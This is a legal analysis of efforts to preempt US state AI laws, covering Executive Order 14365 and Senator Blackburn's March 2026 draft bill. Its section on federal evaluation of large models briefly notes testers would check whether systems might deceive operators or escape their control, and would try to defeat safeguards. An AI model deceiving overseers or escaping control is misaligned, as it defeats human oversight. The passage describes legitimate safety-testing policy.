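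Blackburn's examples of states filling the gap were the ELVIS Act, an Arkansas law that covers sexually explicit AI images of real people, and a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk or harass. The Congressional Progressive Caucus put the 2025 total at around 100 measures in 38 states. Supporters of preemption saw that activity as the problem. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," wrote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Their reasoning is that compliance has a large fixed cost. A company with five employees has to read the same statutes as Google and build the same notices and age checks, but it has far fewer customers to spread the expense across.

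Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, replied that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules. The Center for American Progress added that few state AI laws had been enacted, though the number was growing, and that people who spoke of thousands were counting bills. Many of the laws would not affect a typical startup. North Dakota's stalking law places no burden on a company that sells accounting software, and the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 fall only on large developers.

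The objection is stronger for companion chatbots, where states impose different duties on the same product. Even there, a single federal standard would spare a startup from reading fifty statutes, as a moratorium would, so someone could accept everything Andreessen said and still agree with Blackburn about the moratorium.

Blackburn came to accept the complaint about a patchwork, or at least to repeat it. In July she described different state approaches as "how our federal, constitutional government is supposed to work", because Congress could later "choose among the best of them". In December she said the patchwork had "hindered AI innovation". Both statements are consistent with letting states experiment for a limited time. But when she made the second, Congress had no results to compare from the California and Colorado laws. SB 53 and California's law on companion chatbots were still almost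 two weeks from taking effect, and Colorado had postponed its law to the following June.

Under a moratorium, companies would still have faced generally applicable law, as the R Street Institute argued in defending the June deal, and Blackburn did not go so far as to say they would be answerable to no one. But the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* found very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" covers, and concluded that for any given proposal it is often impossible to say much with certainty about which laws would survive.

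General law also tends to apply after harm has occurred. A parent can sue for negligence once a chatbot has harmed a child, but a state chatbot law can require the company to have a procedure for suicidal users before anyone is hurt. A moratorium would therefore have left companies liable for some harms, under laws that nobody could list in advance, while removing most of the duties states had written to prevent those harms.

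**Must federal protections come first?** As Nguyen explains their case, supporters of the moratorium thought it would give Congress time to write one set of rules, and companies would not have to comply with fifty in the meantime. This would work only if Congress used the time, and Blackburn had already told the Senate that, given its record on technology, there was no reason to expect that.

Blackburn's premises show that Congress should not displace state laws before it has passed its own rules, but not that it should displace them afterwards. A federal minimum standard would fill the gap she complained of and leave states free to do more. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, took a similar position, telling the Associated Press that she favored limited federal legislation on national security and interstate commerce, with states still free to address problems that affect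 their residents.

To argue that states must stop regulating AI once Congress acts, Blackburn needs the complaint about the patchwork of state laws, which was missing from her July argument. She also has to explain why a Congress she considers too slow to regulate AI would update its rules quickly enough once states could no longer step in. She told CNBC that Congress should regulate the uses of technology and "not focus on a given delivery system". A ban on cloning a singer's voice without permission, for example, would still work when the software changed, but this approach would not help with a use that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law.

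### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. Its goal is a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for grounds in existing federal law to override their rules. The Center for American Progress pointed out that a president cannot strike down state laws by executive order.

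The order's first step was to give the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to sue over state AI laws that conflict with that goal. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

To help choose targets, the Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs". The order cites Colorado's original AI law as an example, arguing that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force a model to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. The list also had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. An opponent of SB 53 could argue that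 its reporting duties belong in that category.

The funding conditions use BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had used in June. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, broadly the money left over after paying for networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Federal agencies also had to review their other discretionary grants and decide whether to attach a condition to them. Any such condition would require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

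The order also requires the Federal Communications Commission to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires a model to change truthful answers.

Finally, the order directs two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The draft must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers and computing infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers can add "other topics" to these exceptions.

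The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) calls these exceptions narrow. They limit only what the White House may propose to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list. The exceptions do not mention voice and likeness, so the ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had spent June 2025 trying to protect, would be safe from the legislative proposal only if the advisers chose to add it.

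It was unclear how much of this the administration could carry out. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, called the order "dangerous, and most likely illegal". One critic in E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* argued that a president cannot change the conditions of federal grants after states have received them. That objection is serious for money already awarded but weaker for new grants. Some Republican governors carried on despite the order. DeSantis was still preparing a state AI bill of rights with parental controls and limits on the use of people's likenesses, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

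### How Blackburn received the order

Most of the Republicans in Congress who had fought the moratorium said nothing at first about Trump's executive order. By the afternoon of December 12, The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* had comment from only one of them, Blackburn, who approved. "President Trump is right," she wrote on X, because the country needed federal standards to protect "kids, creators, consumers, and conservatives". She said she looked forward to "continuing to work with the President" on the framework he had requested.

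A week later she announced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which her office said would "codify" the order. "Instead of pushing AI amnesty," she said, Trump had "rightfully called on Congress to pass federal standards and protections".

Blackburn's wording had moved closer to Trump's. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump's AI Executive Order Triggers Concern* (2025) reports that Trump wrote on December 8 that "there must be only one rulebook" for AI. Blackburn now promised "one federal rulebook". Trump's executive order says that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Blackburn replaced consumers with communities in her own list of people to protect, so that it read "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" and matched the order almost item for item.

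Trump and Blackburn did not necessarily mean the same thing by a rulebook. Trump's order calls for a national standard that burdens companies as little as possible, while Blackburn's announcement lists new burdens, starting with a duty of care for AI developers. She explained the idea at more length the following spring in an op-ed, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that technology companies should have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as makers of airplanes and coffee pots do. The op-ed never mentions state laws, so a reader could conclude that the country had no rules for AI. It leaves out the harder question of what one federal rulebook would do to the rules states had already written.

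Davis and Bannon both endorsed the bill in her December announcement. Davis, who had told viewers in June to save state laws from the moratorium, now praised a plan to "end the 50-state patchwork". Bannon said the bill would create "an enforceable federal standard". Both men had helped make "AI amnesty" popular, and their support suggests that they, like Blackburn, understood it as an objection to preemption without federal rules. They may also have trusted the bill because it had Trump's name on it.

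### Was the order the opposite of amnesty?

Blackburn's description fits one part of the order reasonably well. In it, Trump asked for federal legislation that would protect children and creators. The order also did not exempt any company from any state law on the day he signed it. Sacks likewise said that the order was not "an amnesty or moratorium" and that the administration would not challenge every state AI law.

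Even the request to Congress is weaker than "standards and protections" implies. Under the order, the national framework "must forbid" conflicting state laws but only "should" protect children and respect copyrights. The section that commissions the draft legislation calls for a uniform federal policy that preempts state laws, but not for any duties on AI companies.

The lawsuits and funding conditions are much harder to reconcile with what she said. In July Blackburn wrote that states had every right to act until Congress passed federal protections. The order, by contrast, says the administration must act against the most onerous state laws until a "national standard exists". If a state agreed not to enforce its AI law in return for a grant, companies there would be free of that law and would have no federal duty in its place. This is what Blackburn meant by amnesty, on a smaller scale and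 with the state's consent. Of the order's measures, only the disclosure standard might have given companies a federal duty without waiting for Congress, and the order required the Federal Communications Commission only to consider it.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, opposed the order with essentially the same argument Blackburn had made in July. He said Congress had been slow, states were "wisely taking the lead", and Trump was trying to undo their work "without providing any federal regulatory protections".

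Read strictly, Blackburn's sentence about amnesty is about what Trump asked of Congress, so she could say she had praised only the call for legislation. But she said her bill would codify the order, and neither her post on X nor her announcement objected to the lawsuits or the funding conditions. She repeated the amnesty line in March 2026, in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

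By then the order was affecting states run by her own party. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported on March 6 that Republican legislators in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills, out of concern for children, jobs and privacy, but feared angering the White House. The administration was telling states to hold off in almost all cases until Congress passed a federal framework, which it had not done.

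## What the March 2026 draft would do to state laws

Blackburn released her proposal for that framework, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, on March 18, 2026. The 291-page draft would do much less to state law than its full title suggests, which refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Only one clause would displace state laws that don't conflict with the draft, and that clause exempts laws that states have already passed.

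The draft combines several bills, including KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. Most of its clauses on state law apply only to their own title or section, so a state law on social media would face a different test from a state law on voice cloning. Section 1701, near the end, applies to the whole draft.

### Child safety online

Title IV contains KOSA, which would require online platforms to protect users under 17. Under section 441, the title would preempt a state law "only to the extent that" it conflicts with the title. It would not stop a state from enacting a law that provides "greater protection to minors".

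The sentence on greater protection would matter if, for example, a state required platforms to check their users' ages. KOSA would not require age checks. A platform could argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that federal law had deliberately left the choice to companies and the state was taking it away. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had no sentence letting states go further, but under section 441 the state could reply that age checks give minors greater protection and that Congress had told courts not to read the title as forbidding them. The platform would then have to argue that age checks do not protect minors, perhaps because they expose children's data.

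The sentence covers only protections for minors, but part of Title IV would let users of any age switch off algorithms that rank content using their personal data. The sentence would not protect a state's stronger algorithm rules for adults, though those rules would stand unless they conflicted with Title IV.

Blackburn's draft would also limit how states use their own consumer protection laws. Only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce KOSA's central requirement, a duty of care set out in section 412. Some states' consumer protection laws let the attorney general treat a breach of a federal rule as a breach of state law. Under section 419, however, a violation of the duty of care could not "form the basis of liability" in a state attorney general's suit under state law. Tennessee's attorney general could still sue a platform for deceiving parents, but would have to prove a violation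 of Tennessee's own law.

### Chatbots

Title V contains the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot providers to verify users' ages and block people under 18 from using AI companions. Under section 505(e), nothing in the title would "prohibit or otherwise affect the enforcement" of a state law that is "at least as protective of users" of chatbots as the title is.

This is also a floor, but it could be hard to apply because a state law might be stricter than Title V on one subject and silent on another. If a state let teenagers use AI companions but restricted what the companions could say to them, a company could argue that the law was less protective overall. The state would want the court to compare the two laws rule by rule. The clause refers to the title as a whole, which helps the company, but it does not tell courts how to make the comparison.

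Protections for users can also conflict. A state law that barred chatbot providers from asking for government identification would protect users' privacy but make it harder to keep children out. The clause does not specify which kind of protection counts.

A state law less protective than the title would not necessarily be preempted, because section 505(e) identifies laws that are safe from preemption but does not itself preempt any. A less protective law would be preempted only if it conflicted with the title under the ordinary rules of preemption. California, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. The draft would require a reminder every 30 minutes for all users. A company that reminded all users every 30 minutes would comply with both.

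This part of the draft has no express preemption language, though other parts do. A company might still argue that Congress implicitly preempted weaker state laws by sparing those at least as protective as the federal law, but the omission makes that argument seem weak.

### Product liability

Title VII would let people sue AI developers in federal court for harm their products cause. Under section 734, the title "supersedes State law only where State law conflicts with the provisions" of the title. Unlike section 441, section 734 does not explicitly allow states to provide stronger protection.

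A developer might use that omission to challenge state product liability law. Title VII would usually require someone who claims that an AI product was defectively designed to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. Some states let injured people win certain design cases without that proof, and a developer could argue that those rules conflict with the federal one.

I think that argument would probably fail.

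The alternative-design requirement would apply to suits under the new federal right to sue, so it would not govern state-law suits. Section 721 would also bar developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability under "applicable State law", which implies that state liability would continue.

Section 734 is more likely to affect state laws that shield developers. If a state gave immunity to any developer that followed an approved safety standard, that immunity could not block a federal suit under Title VII, because following a safety rule would count in the developer's favor but would not by itself defeat a claim.

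Title VII could even give state AI rules more force. If a product violated "an applicable covered product safety statute", a court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. The draft does not require the statute to be federal, so a family might use a state's chatbot safety law to prove its case in federal court, even if the state law did not let individuals sue.

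### Digital replicas

The draft sets a federal ceiling only in section 1202(g), part of the NO FAKES Act. The act would create a federal right to control digital replicas of one's voice and appearance. It would preempt any state-law claim that protects a person's voice or likeness against a digital replica "in an expressive work", even if the claim doesn't conflict with the federal right.

The clause then exempts most of the state law that exists today:

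- claims regarding digital replicas that existed under state statutes or common law on the day before enactment;
- claims that existed on that day against anyone who distributes a product or service capable of producing digital replicas;
- claims under state statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever the state passes them.

The clause would in effect freeze this part of state law. Tennessee could keep its existing claims, but a state without a voice-cloning law would have to pass one before the draft became law or rely on the federal right. If Tennessee later amended the ELVIS Act to cover a new kind of imitation, the new claim would probably not qualify for the exemption. Whether the exemption would cover a state law that had been signed but was not yet in effect is less clear, because the claim might not yet be "in existence".

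The ceiling also leaves room for some new state laws. Blackburn's draft does not define "expressive work", but the phrase presumably covers songs and films and probably does not cover a scam phone call in a relative's cloned voice, so states could still create new claims for such calls. They could also pass new criminal laws, since the clause preempts only a "cause of action", meaning a ground for a lawsuit.

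### Titles without a preemption clause

Four titles that would put duties on AI companies do not mention preemption: Title I on chatbot developers' duty of care, Title II on reporting job losses, Title VI on federal testing of advanced models, and Title VIII on audits for political bias. A state law in these areas would be overridden only if a court inferred preemption.

Courts would be unlikely to find field preemption, because the draft assumes throughout that states will keep regulating. Congress also would not yet have designed a permanent system of federal oversight for advanced AI, so it would be hard to argue that it had left states nothing to add. Title VI would give the Energy Department 360 days to recommend such a system, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

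Conflict preemption is a more realistic risk, especially once agencies start writing rules. Title I would require the Federal Trade Commission to set "minimum reasonable safeguards" for chatbots. The word "minimum" would not necessarily protect stricter state laws. The statute in *Geier* also described federal car-safety standards as minimums, and the Supreme Court still found that one of them preempted a state negligence suit. If the commission deliberately let companies choose among several safeguards, a company could use *Geier* to challenge a state law that required one of them.

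Title III would help the states by repealing Section 230 two years after enactment. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether it blocks suits under state likeness laws. Repeal would settle that question in favor of a singer who wanted to sue a platform under the ELVIS Act for hosting a cloned song.

The draft's copyright provisions would leave in place the Copyright Act's preemption of state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. A state law requiring permission to train AI on songs might therefore be preempted whether or not Congress passed the draft.

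### Section 1701

Section 1701 of Blackburn's draft, headed "Preemption", limits preemption. It overrides the rest of the draft, so nothing in the draft would preempt "any generally applicable law". The section gives as examples "a body of common law" and "a scheme of sectoral governance", which presumably means a state's regulation of a particular field, such as insurance or medicine. It then includes any law or regulation "that may address artificial intelligence".

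The last phrase has two readings. On a broad reading, section 1701 protects every state law that addresses AI, including SB 53. On a narrow reading, it protects generally applicable laws that happen to deal with AI, such as a fraud statute that a legislature has amended to mention deepfakes.

The narrow reading is better. If every AI law qualified, the words "generally applicable" would add nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant. The broad reading would also leave the digital-replica clause with nothing to preempt. The Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the March draft, also supports the narrow reading. It describes the section as protecting "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence", which covers AI laws only if they are generally applicable. But a court might give the summary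 little weight because Congress would not be voting on it.

A law written only for AI probably would not count as generally applicable. Some laws would be hard to classify. Tennessee's SB 1580, which bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, applies only to AI, but Tennessee could defend it as part of its system for licensing therapists.

Even on the narrow reading, section 1701 is more favorable to states than the 2025 deal. Both texts refer to laws that "may address" AI, but the March draft drops the test of whether a law places an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

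Section 1701 would undo part of the digital-replica clause, because courts treat its word "notwithstanding" as a strong sign that one provision overrides another. If a state's courts first recognized a common-law right to control one's voice after enactment, the digital-replica clause on its own would preempt a claim over an AI-generated song, but section 1701 protects common law and would prevail. If the state legislature instead passed a statute only against AI voice clones, section 1701 would not protect it because it would not be generally applicable, and the digital-replica clause would preempt it for songs and other expressive works.

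The exemption for generally applicable laws gives states a way around the ceiling. A legislature could ban unauthorized imitations of a person's voice by any means, including human impersonators, and argue that the law was generally applicable. The March draft would give states a good reason to try this. In 2025, the R Street Institute worried that states would use such an exemption to regulate AI without naming it.

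### What changed after December

Blackburn's earlier plan would have displaced more state law. Her office's summary of that plan, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* (December 19, 2025), has the same title as the March summary but describes a different bill.

Section 4, as summarized in December, would have required large developers to manage catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also have preempted state laws on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. In effect, Blackburn proposed to put California's approach into federal law and preempt the state's own version. California's SB 53 imposes similar duties and uses much the same language to stop cities and counties from making their own rules.

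None of the March draft's 17 titles contains those duties or that preemption clause. Title VI, on federal testing, covers the closest subject, but it was already a separate item in December and has no preemption clause. Blackburn removed the main threat to SB 53 when she dropped section 4, but she also removed the federal duties that would have replaced that law.

The change on digital replicas is harder to judge. Blackburn's office wrote in December that the bill would "largely preempt" state laws on the subject "to create a workable national standard". The March summary's entry on digital replicas does not mention preemption, although the March text has the clause that freezes state law. Blackburn may have narrowed the clause, or the December summary may have described a similar clause loosely. She did not publish bill text in December that would show which.

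Both the December and March versions protect generally applicable law. Some law-firm summaries still describe the December version, so their statements about preemption of state catastrophic-risk rules do not apply to the March draft.

### Four state laws under the draft

**The ELVIS Act** would survive under the draft's express exemptions. If a singer sued the maker of a voice-cloning app under the Tennessee law and the company argued that the new federal right preempted the claim, the singer could cite section 1202(g), which spares claims that existed before enactment against companies that distribute such tools. A separate exemption would cover a suit against whoever published the cloned song. The ELVIS Act never uses the term "digital replica", but the exemption for existing claims covers those "regarding" a digital replica. The exemption for sexually explicit and election-related replicas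 requires a statute "specifically regulating" them, which suggests that the law behind an existing claim need not be so specific.

The company might also cite *Geier*, where a savings clause did not protect a state negligence suit from preemption. Section 1202(g) is worded more strongly than that clause, because it says that nothing in the section may be construed to preempt the claims it lists. The singer would mainly have to show the date of Tennessee's law under the March draft, whereas she might have had to litigate the burden test first under the 2025 deal.

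**SB 53** would survive because nothing in the draft displaces it. The draft expressly protects generally applicable laws, but SB 53 probably isn't one because it applies only to AI developers. A developer challenging SB 53 would have to argue that it conflicts with the Energy Department's testing program, which would cover models above the same computing threshold. The most likely conflict is over secrecy, because the federal tests could be classified while SB 53 requires developers to publish information about risk. But SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law, so a company could obey both.

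It is harder to say whether the draft would block California's November proposals, which include independent testing and emergency shutdowns. Blackburn's draft would require developers to take part in the federal testing program and hand over information, but the department would not approve models. Shutting down a tested model would therefore not overrule a federal decision that it was safe, though a developer might still argue that California could not do it. If Congress later adopted a licensing system on the department's recommendation, a state shutdown could overrule such a decision.

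**Colorado's SB 26-189** would also survive because no clause in the draft would preempt it. A business could tell a rejected job applicant what part an automated system played, as Colorado requires, and still arrange the annual audit for political bias that Title VIII would require of the system's provider. This is surprising because the bill was supposed to codify Trump's executive order, which had singled out Colorado's original AI law for criticism.

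New York's ban on "unsafe" chatbot features is a good test of section 505(e). A homework chatbot used by a 15-year-old in Buffalo is probably not an AI companion, so Title V would let the teenager use it. New York's ban would forbid the chatbot to flatter the teenager or encourage secrecy. The company could obey both laws by removing those features for minors.

If the company sued, New York would argue that its law was at least as protective as Title V. The company might answer that Title V is more protective overall because it requires age verification and bans companions for minors. New York has the better case on flattery and secrecy, which Title V does not address. Even if New York lost on the comparison, its law would stand unless the company showed an actual conflict.

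| State law | Under the December summary | Under the March draft | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | At risk from a plan to "largely preempt" digital-replica laws | Survives; section 1202(g) protects existing claims | Claims that Tennessee adds after enactment |
| SB 53 | Preempted, with similar federal duties in its place | Survives; no clause displaces it | Conflict with a later federal oversight system |
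| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No preemption mentioned | Survives; no clause displaces it | Little, unless Congress adds a clause |
| New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features | No preemption mentioned | Survives; section 505(e) probably protects it | How courts compare a state law with Title V; future federal rules |

### How close the draft comes to one rulebook

As soon as the draft took effect, AI companies would have to follow the new federal statute in addition to all four of these state laws. That includes small companies like the five-person startup in Andreessen's argument about the patchwork.

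The draft might still make the differences between states less important. A company that verified every user's age would usually satisfy Colorado's and Georgia's weaker rules on estimating age. If minors could not use AI companions, the states' different rules on what companions may say to minors would apply less often. But state requirements that go beyond the strict federal floor would remain. Companies would still need to follow state procedures for users who talk about suicide and prepare for California's independent audits, and they could still face private lawsuits in Oregon.

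Blackburn could fairly call the draft a national rulebook in the sense that it would set minimum rules in every state, including those with no AI laws. But states could still have their own rules, so the draft would not fulfill her promise to "solve the patchwork of state laws". Its only real limit on state laws would keep the patchwork from growing in one area, digital replicas in expressive works, and that limit has exceptions.

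Because this was a discussion draft, Blackburn could still add a broader preemption clause, as the White House wanted. She would then have to specify which of these state laws to override, a choice the March text did not require.

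## The duties the draft would place on AI companies

Blackburn's March draft would displace few state laws but create many federal duties for AI companies. In *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed.

Most of the duties come from earlier bills, many of which other senators wrote. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) identifies the sponsors of the main bills and notes that committees had generally not yet debated and amended them in the current Congress. According to the law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), three of the bills appear in the draft almost word for word. Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance in its current form but expected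 many of its provisions, including those on liability, evaluation and youth safety, to reappear in narrower bills.

| Duty | Who would have to comply | Who could enforce it | Penalty | Earlier bill and lead sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (Title I) | Chatbot developers | FTC; state attorneys general | FTC civil penalties; damages | None named |
| Protection of minors online (Title IV) | Social networks, games, messaging and streaming services | FTC; state attorneys general for some duties | FTC civil penalties; damages | KOSA, Blackburn |
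| Age checks and no AI companions for minors (Title V) | Chatbot providers | US attorney general; states, for court orders only | Up to $100,000 per violation | GUARD Act, Hawley |
| Federal evaluation (Title VI) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Not specified | At least $1 million a day | Evaluation bill, Hawley |
| Product liability (Title VII) | Developers and some deployers | Injured people; US and state attorneys general | Damages; civil penalties of no stated amount | AI LEAD Act, Durbin |
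| Political-bias audits (Title VIII) | Providers of high-risk systems | FTC | FTC civil penalties | None named |
| Digital replicas (Title XII) | Distributors of replicas and cloning tools; online services | People imitated, their heirs and record companies | Fixed sums from $5,000, or actual losses if greater | NO FAKES Act, Coons |
| Permission to train on copyrighted works (Title XV) | AI developers | Copyright owners | Ordinary copyright damages | None named |

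### Reasonable care by chatbot developers

Section 101 of Blackburn's draft would require every chatbot developer to take reasonable care to "prevent and mitigate harms to users". The duty would cover a harm if a reasonable person would agree that the developer could have foreseen it and that the chatbot's design, development or operation contributed to it. The duty would protect adults as well as children. Section 101 does not list which harms it covers, so a developer might have to guard against suicide, financial loss and bad medical advice.

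The draft gives the FTC no deadline for writing its minimum safeguards. Until the FTC wrote them, developers would have little guidance beyond the word "reasonable". Blackburn's December plan was more specific. According to her office, it would have required companies to regularly assess how their algorithms, data practices and techniques for keeping users engaged contribute to harm. The March draft omits these assessments, although the FTC could require them as one of its safeguards.

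A breach of section 101 would count as a violation of an FTC rule. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can fine one that knowingly breaks a rule. The fine is currently a little over $50,000 per violation. The draft does not let injured users sue under section 101, so they would have to use the product liability title.

State attorneys general could sue for damages and court orders, but the clause that gives them this power refers to violations by a "covered platform", a term that Title I never defines. KOSA, Blackburn's own social media bill, does define it, and section 101's test for foreseeable harm also closely follows KOSA's. Someone seems to have adapted KOSA's text and missed this term. A court would probably read it to mean a chatbot developer, because the clause would otherwise have no effect.

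### Minors on online platforms

KOSA, which makes up most of Title IV, is the part of the draft most closely associated with Blackburn. Duball explains in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill, but that it stalled in the House over First Amendment concerns. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in May 2025.

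Blackburn's version would apply to social networks, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 use or are likely to use. These platforms would have to take reasonable care when designing features that keep minors online, such as infinite scrolling, notifications and rewards for time spent. The aim is to prevent listed harms, including eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The duty would not require a platform to stop a minor from deliberately searching for something.

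KOSA's other duties are more concrete. When a platform knows that a user is a minor, or when the circumstances make it obvious, it would have to:

- set privacy and safety controls to the most protective level it offers;
- let the minor limit who can contact them and turn off personalized recommendations;
- give parents tools to restrict purchases and time spent, switched on by default for children under 13;
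- refuse to show the minor advertisements for drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling.

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States would also have to answer reports of harm to a minor within 10 days. The largest social networks would have to publish an annual report based on an independent audit. Most of these duties would begin 18 months after enactment.

Few of KOSA's duties would apply to a chatbot. KOSA defines an online platform as a service that mainly provides a forum for content from its users, whereas a chatbot mainly provides its own content. The draft doesn't define "messaging application", so the FTC might argue that the term covers companion apps, but it more naturally means an app for writing to other people.

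Ariel Fox Johnson, a lawyer who advises on children's privacy, told Duball she was not surprised to see KOSA in an AI bill, because AI raises safety concerns for children at least as great as those on the platforms KOSA was written for. KOSA would mostly regulate social networks, although those concerns may be a good reason to regulate both. Titles I and V would matter much more to a developer whose only product is a chatbot.

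### Age checks and the ban on AI companions

Title V contains the GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, but its age checks would affect far more people, because Blackburn's draft defines a chatbot broadly enough to include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The draft exempts only bots confined to a narrow purpose, such as tracking parcels. Every user would need an account and would have to verify their age, whatever they used the chatbot for. On the day the title took effect, providers would have to freeze all existing accounts until their owners had proved their ages. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. A provider could ask for government identification or use another commercially reasonable method that reliably separates adults from minors, and it would have to recheck accounts periodically.

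Providers would collect a lot of sensitive information when verifying ages, so the draft would require them to collect only what they needed, encrypt it when transmitting it, and not sell or share it. Duball points out that the FTC had recently encouraged companies to verify ages while promising not to enforce certain rules on the data they collect. Title V would have the Justice Department, not the FTC, enforce companies' new duties to protect that data.

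The ban would apply to a chatbot that gives humanlike responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, so the provider's intentions would matter. A homework assistant would not become an AI companion just because a teenager treated it as a friend, but a company that gave it a name and a backstory and had it ask about the teenager's feelings would risk bringing it under the ban.

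Title V also has rules about what chatbots tell users, including adults. At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes afterwards, a chatbot would have to say that it is not human. It could not claim to be a licensed professional, and would have to remind users at regular intervals that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

The US attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. The draft treats every violation separately but doesn't specify whether admitting 1,000 minors would be one violation or 1,000. If it were 1,000, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. State attorneys general could only ask a court to stop the violation.

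The title would also create two federal crimes. The first would apply to a company that made a chatbot available knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it might solicit minors to engage in or describe sexually explicit conduct. The second would cover chatbots that encourage users of any age to commit suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Each would carry a fine of up to $100,000 per offense and no prison term.

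### Federal evaluation of the largest models

Title VI comes from another Hawley bill. It would set up a program at the Energy Department to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Testers would look for signs that a system might escape its operators' control, deceive them, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also try to defeat its safeguards, as a skilled attacker would.

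Blackburn's draft would require developers to take part in the program and hand over any material the department needed. This could include a system's code, its training data and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run a copy of it. No one could release a system, whether for sale or for free, without meeting these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Unlike most of the draft's penalties, it has a minimum but no maximum. The title does not specify who would impose it.

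The ban on release would not apply to a developer that participated and provided information, even if its system had performed badly in the tests. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the draft does not require the developer to follow the recommendations.

The draft also leaves open when a developer has participated enough. It does not give the department a deadline for finishing its tests or specify whether a company must wait for the results. If participation meant cooperating with requests, a company could release its model while testers were still working. If it meant completing the evaluation, a slow department could delay a release for months without finding the model unsafe. For a company whose main product is its newest model, this ambiguity could matter more than the fine.

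Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Duball that no American regulator had ever made the right to operate depend on "surrendering your entire intellectual property to a government agency on demand". The draft limits requests to material that is "necessary to carry out the program", but the department would decide what was necessary. Leong also asked what would stop the government from using the material for other purposes. Title VI itself does not address this, but Title IX, which would put the Commerce Department's voluntary AI testing center into law, restricts access to companies' confidential material and exempts it from public records requests. Blackburn could fix this fairly easily by giving mandatory submissions similar protection.

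A threshold based on computing power is also an imperfect test of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A future model could fall below the threshold and be more capable than one above it today. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

### Suits for defective AI products

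Title VII contains the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin that Hawley cosponsored. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over physical, financial, reputational or psychological harm.

Under Blackburn's draft, an injured person could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, or broke a specific promise about the product, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In each case, they would also have to show that this caused their harm.

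The fourth ground would impose *strict liability*, which means that a developer could be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The claim would be about the product itself, whereas someone alleging carelessness would have to show what the developer did wrong. The draft is less clear about whether a person using this ground would have to prove that the developer could have adopted a safer design. It generally requires that proof for claims of "unreasonably dangerous" design, a phrase that suggests strict liability, but its cross-reference is to the ground based on carelessness.

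Companies that deploy someone else's AI system would face less liability than its developer. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Otherwise, a court would generally have to dismiss the deployer from the case once the developer was a party.

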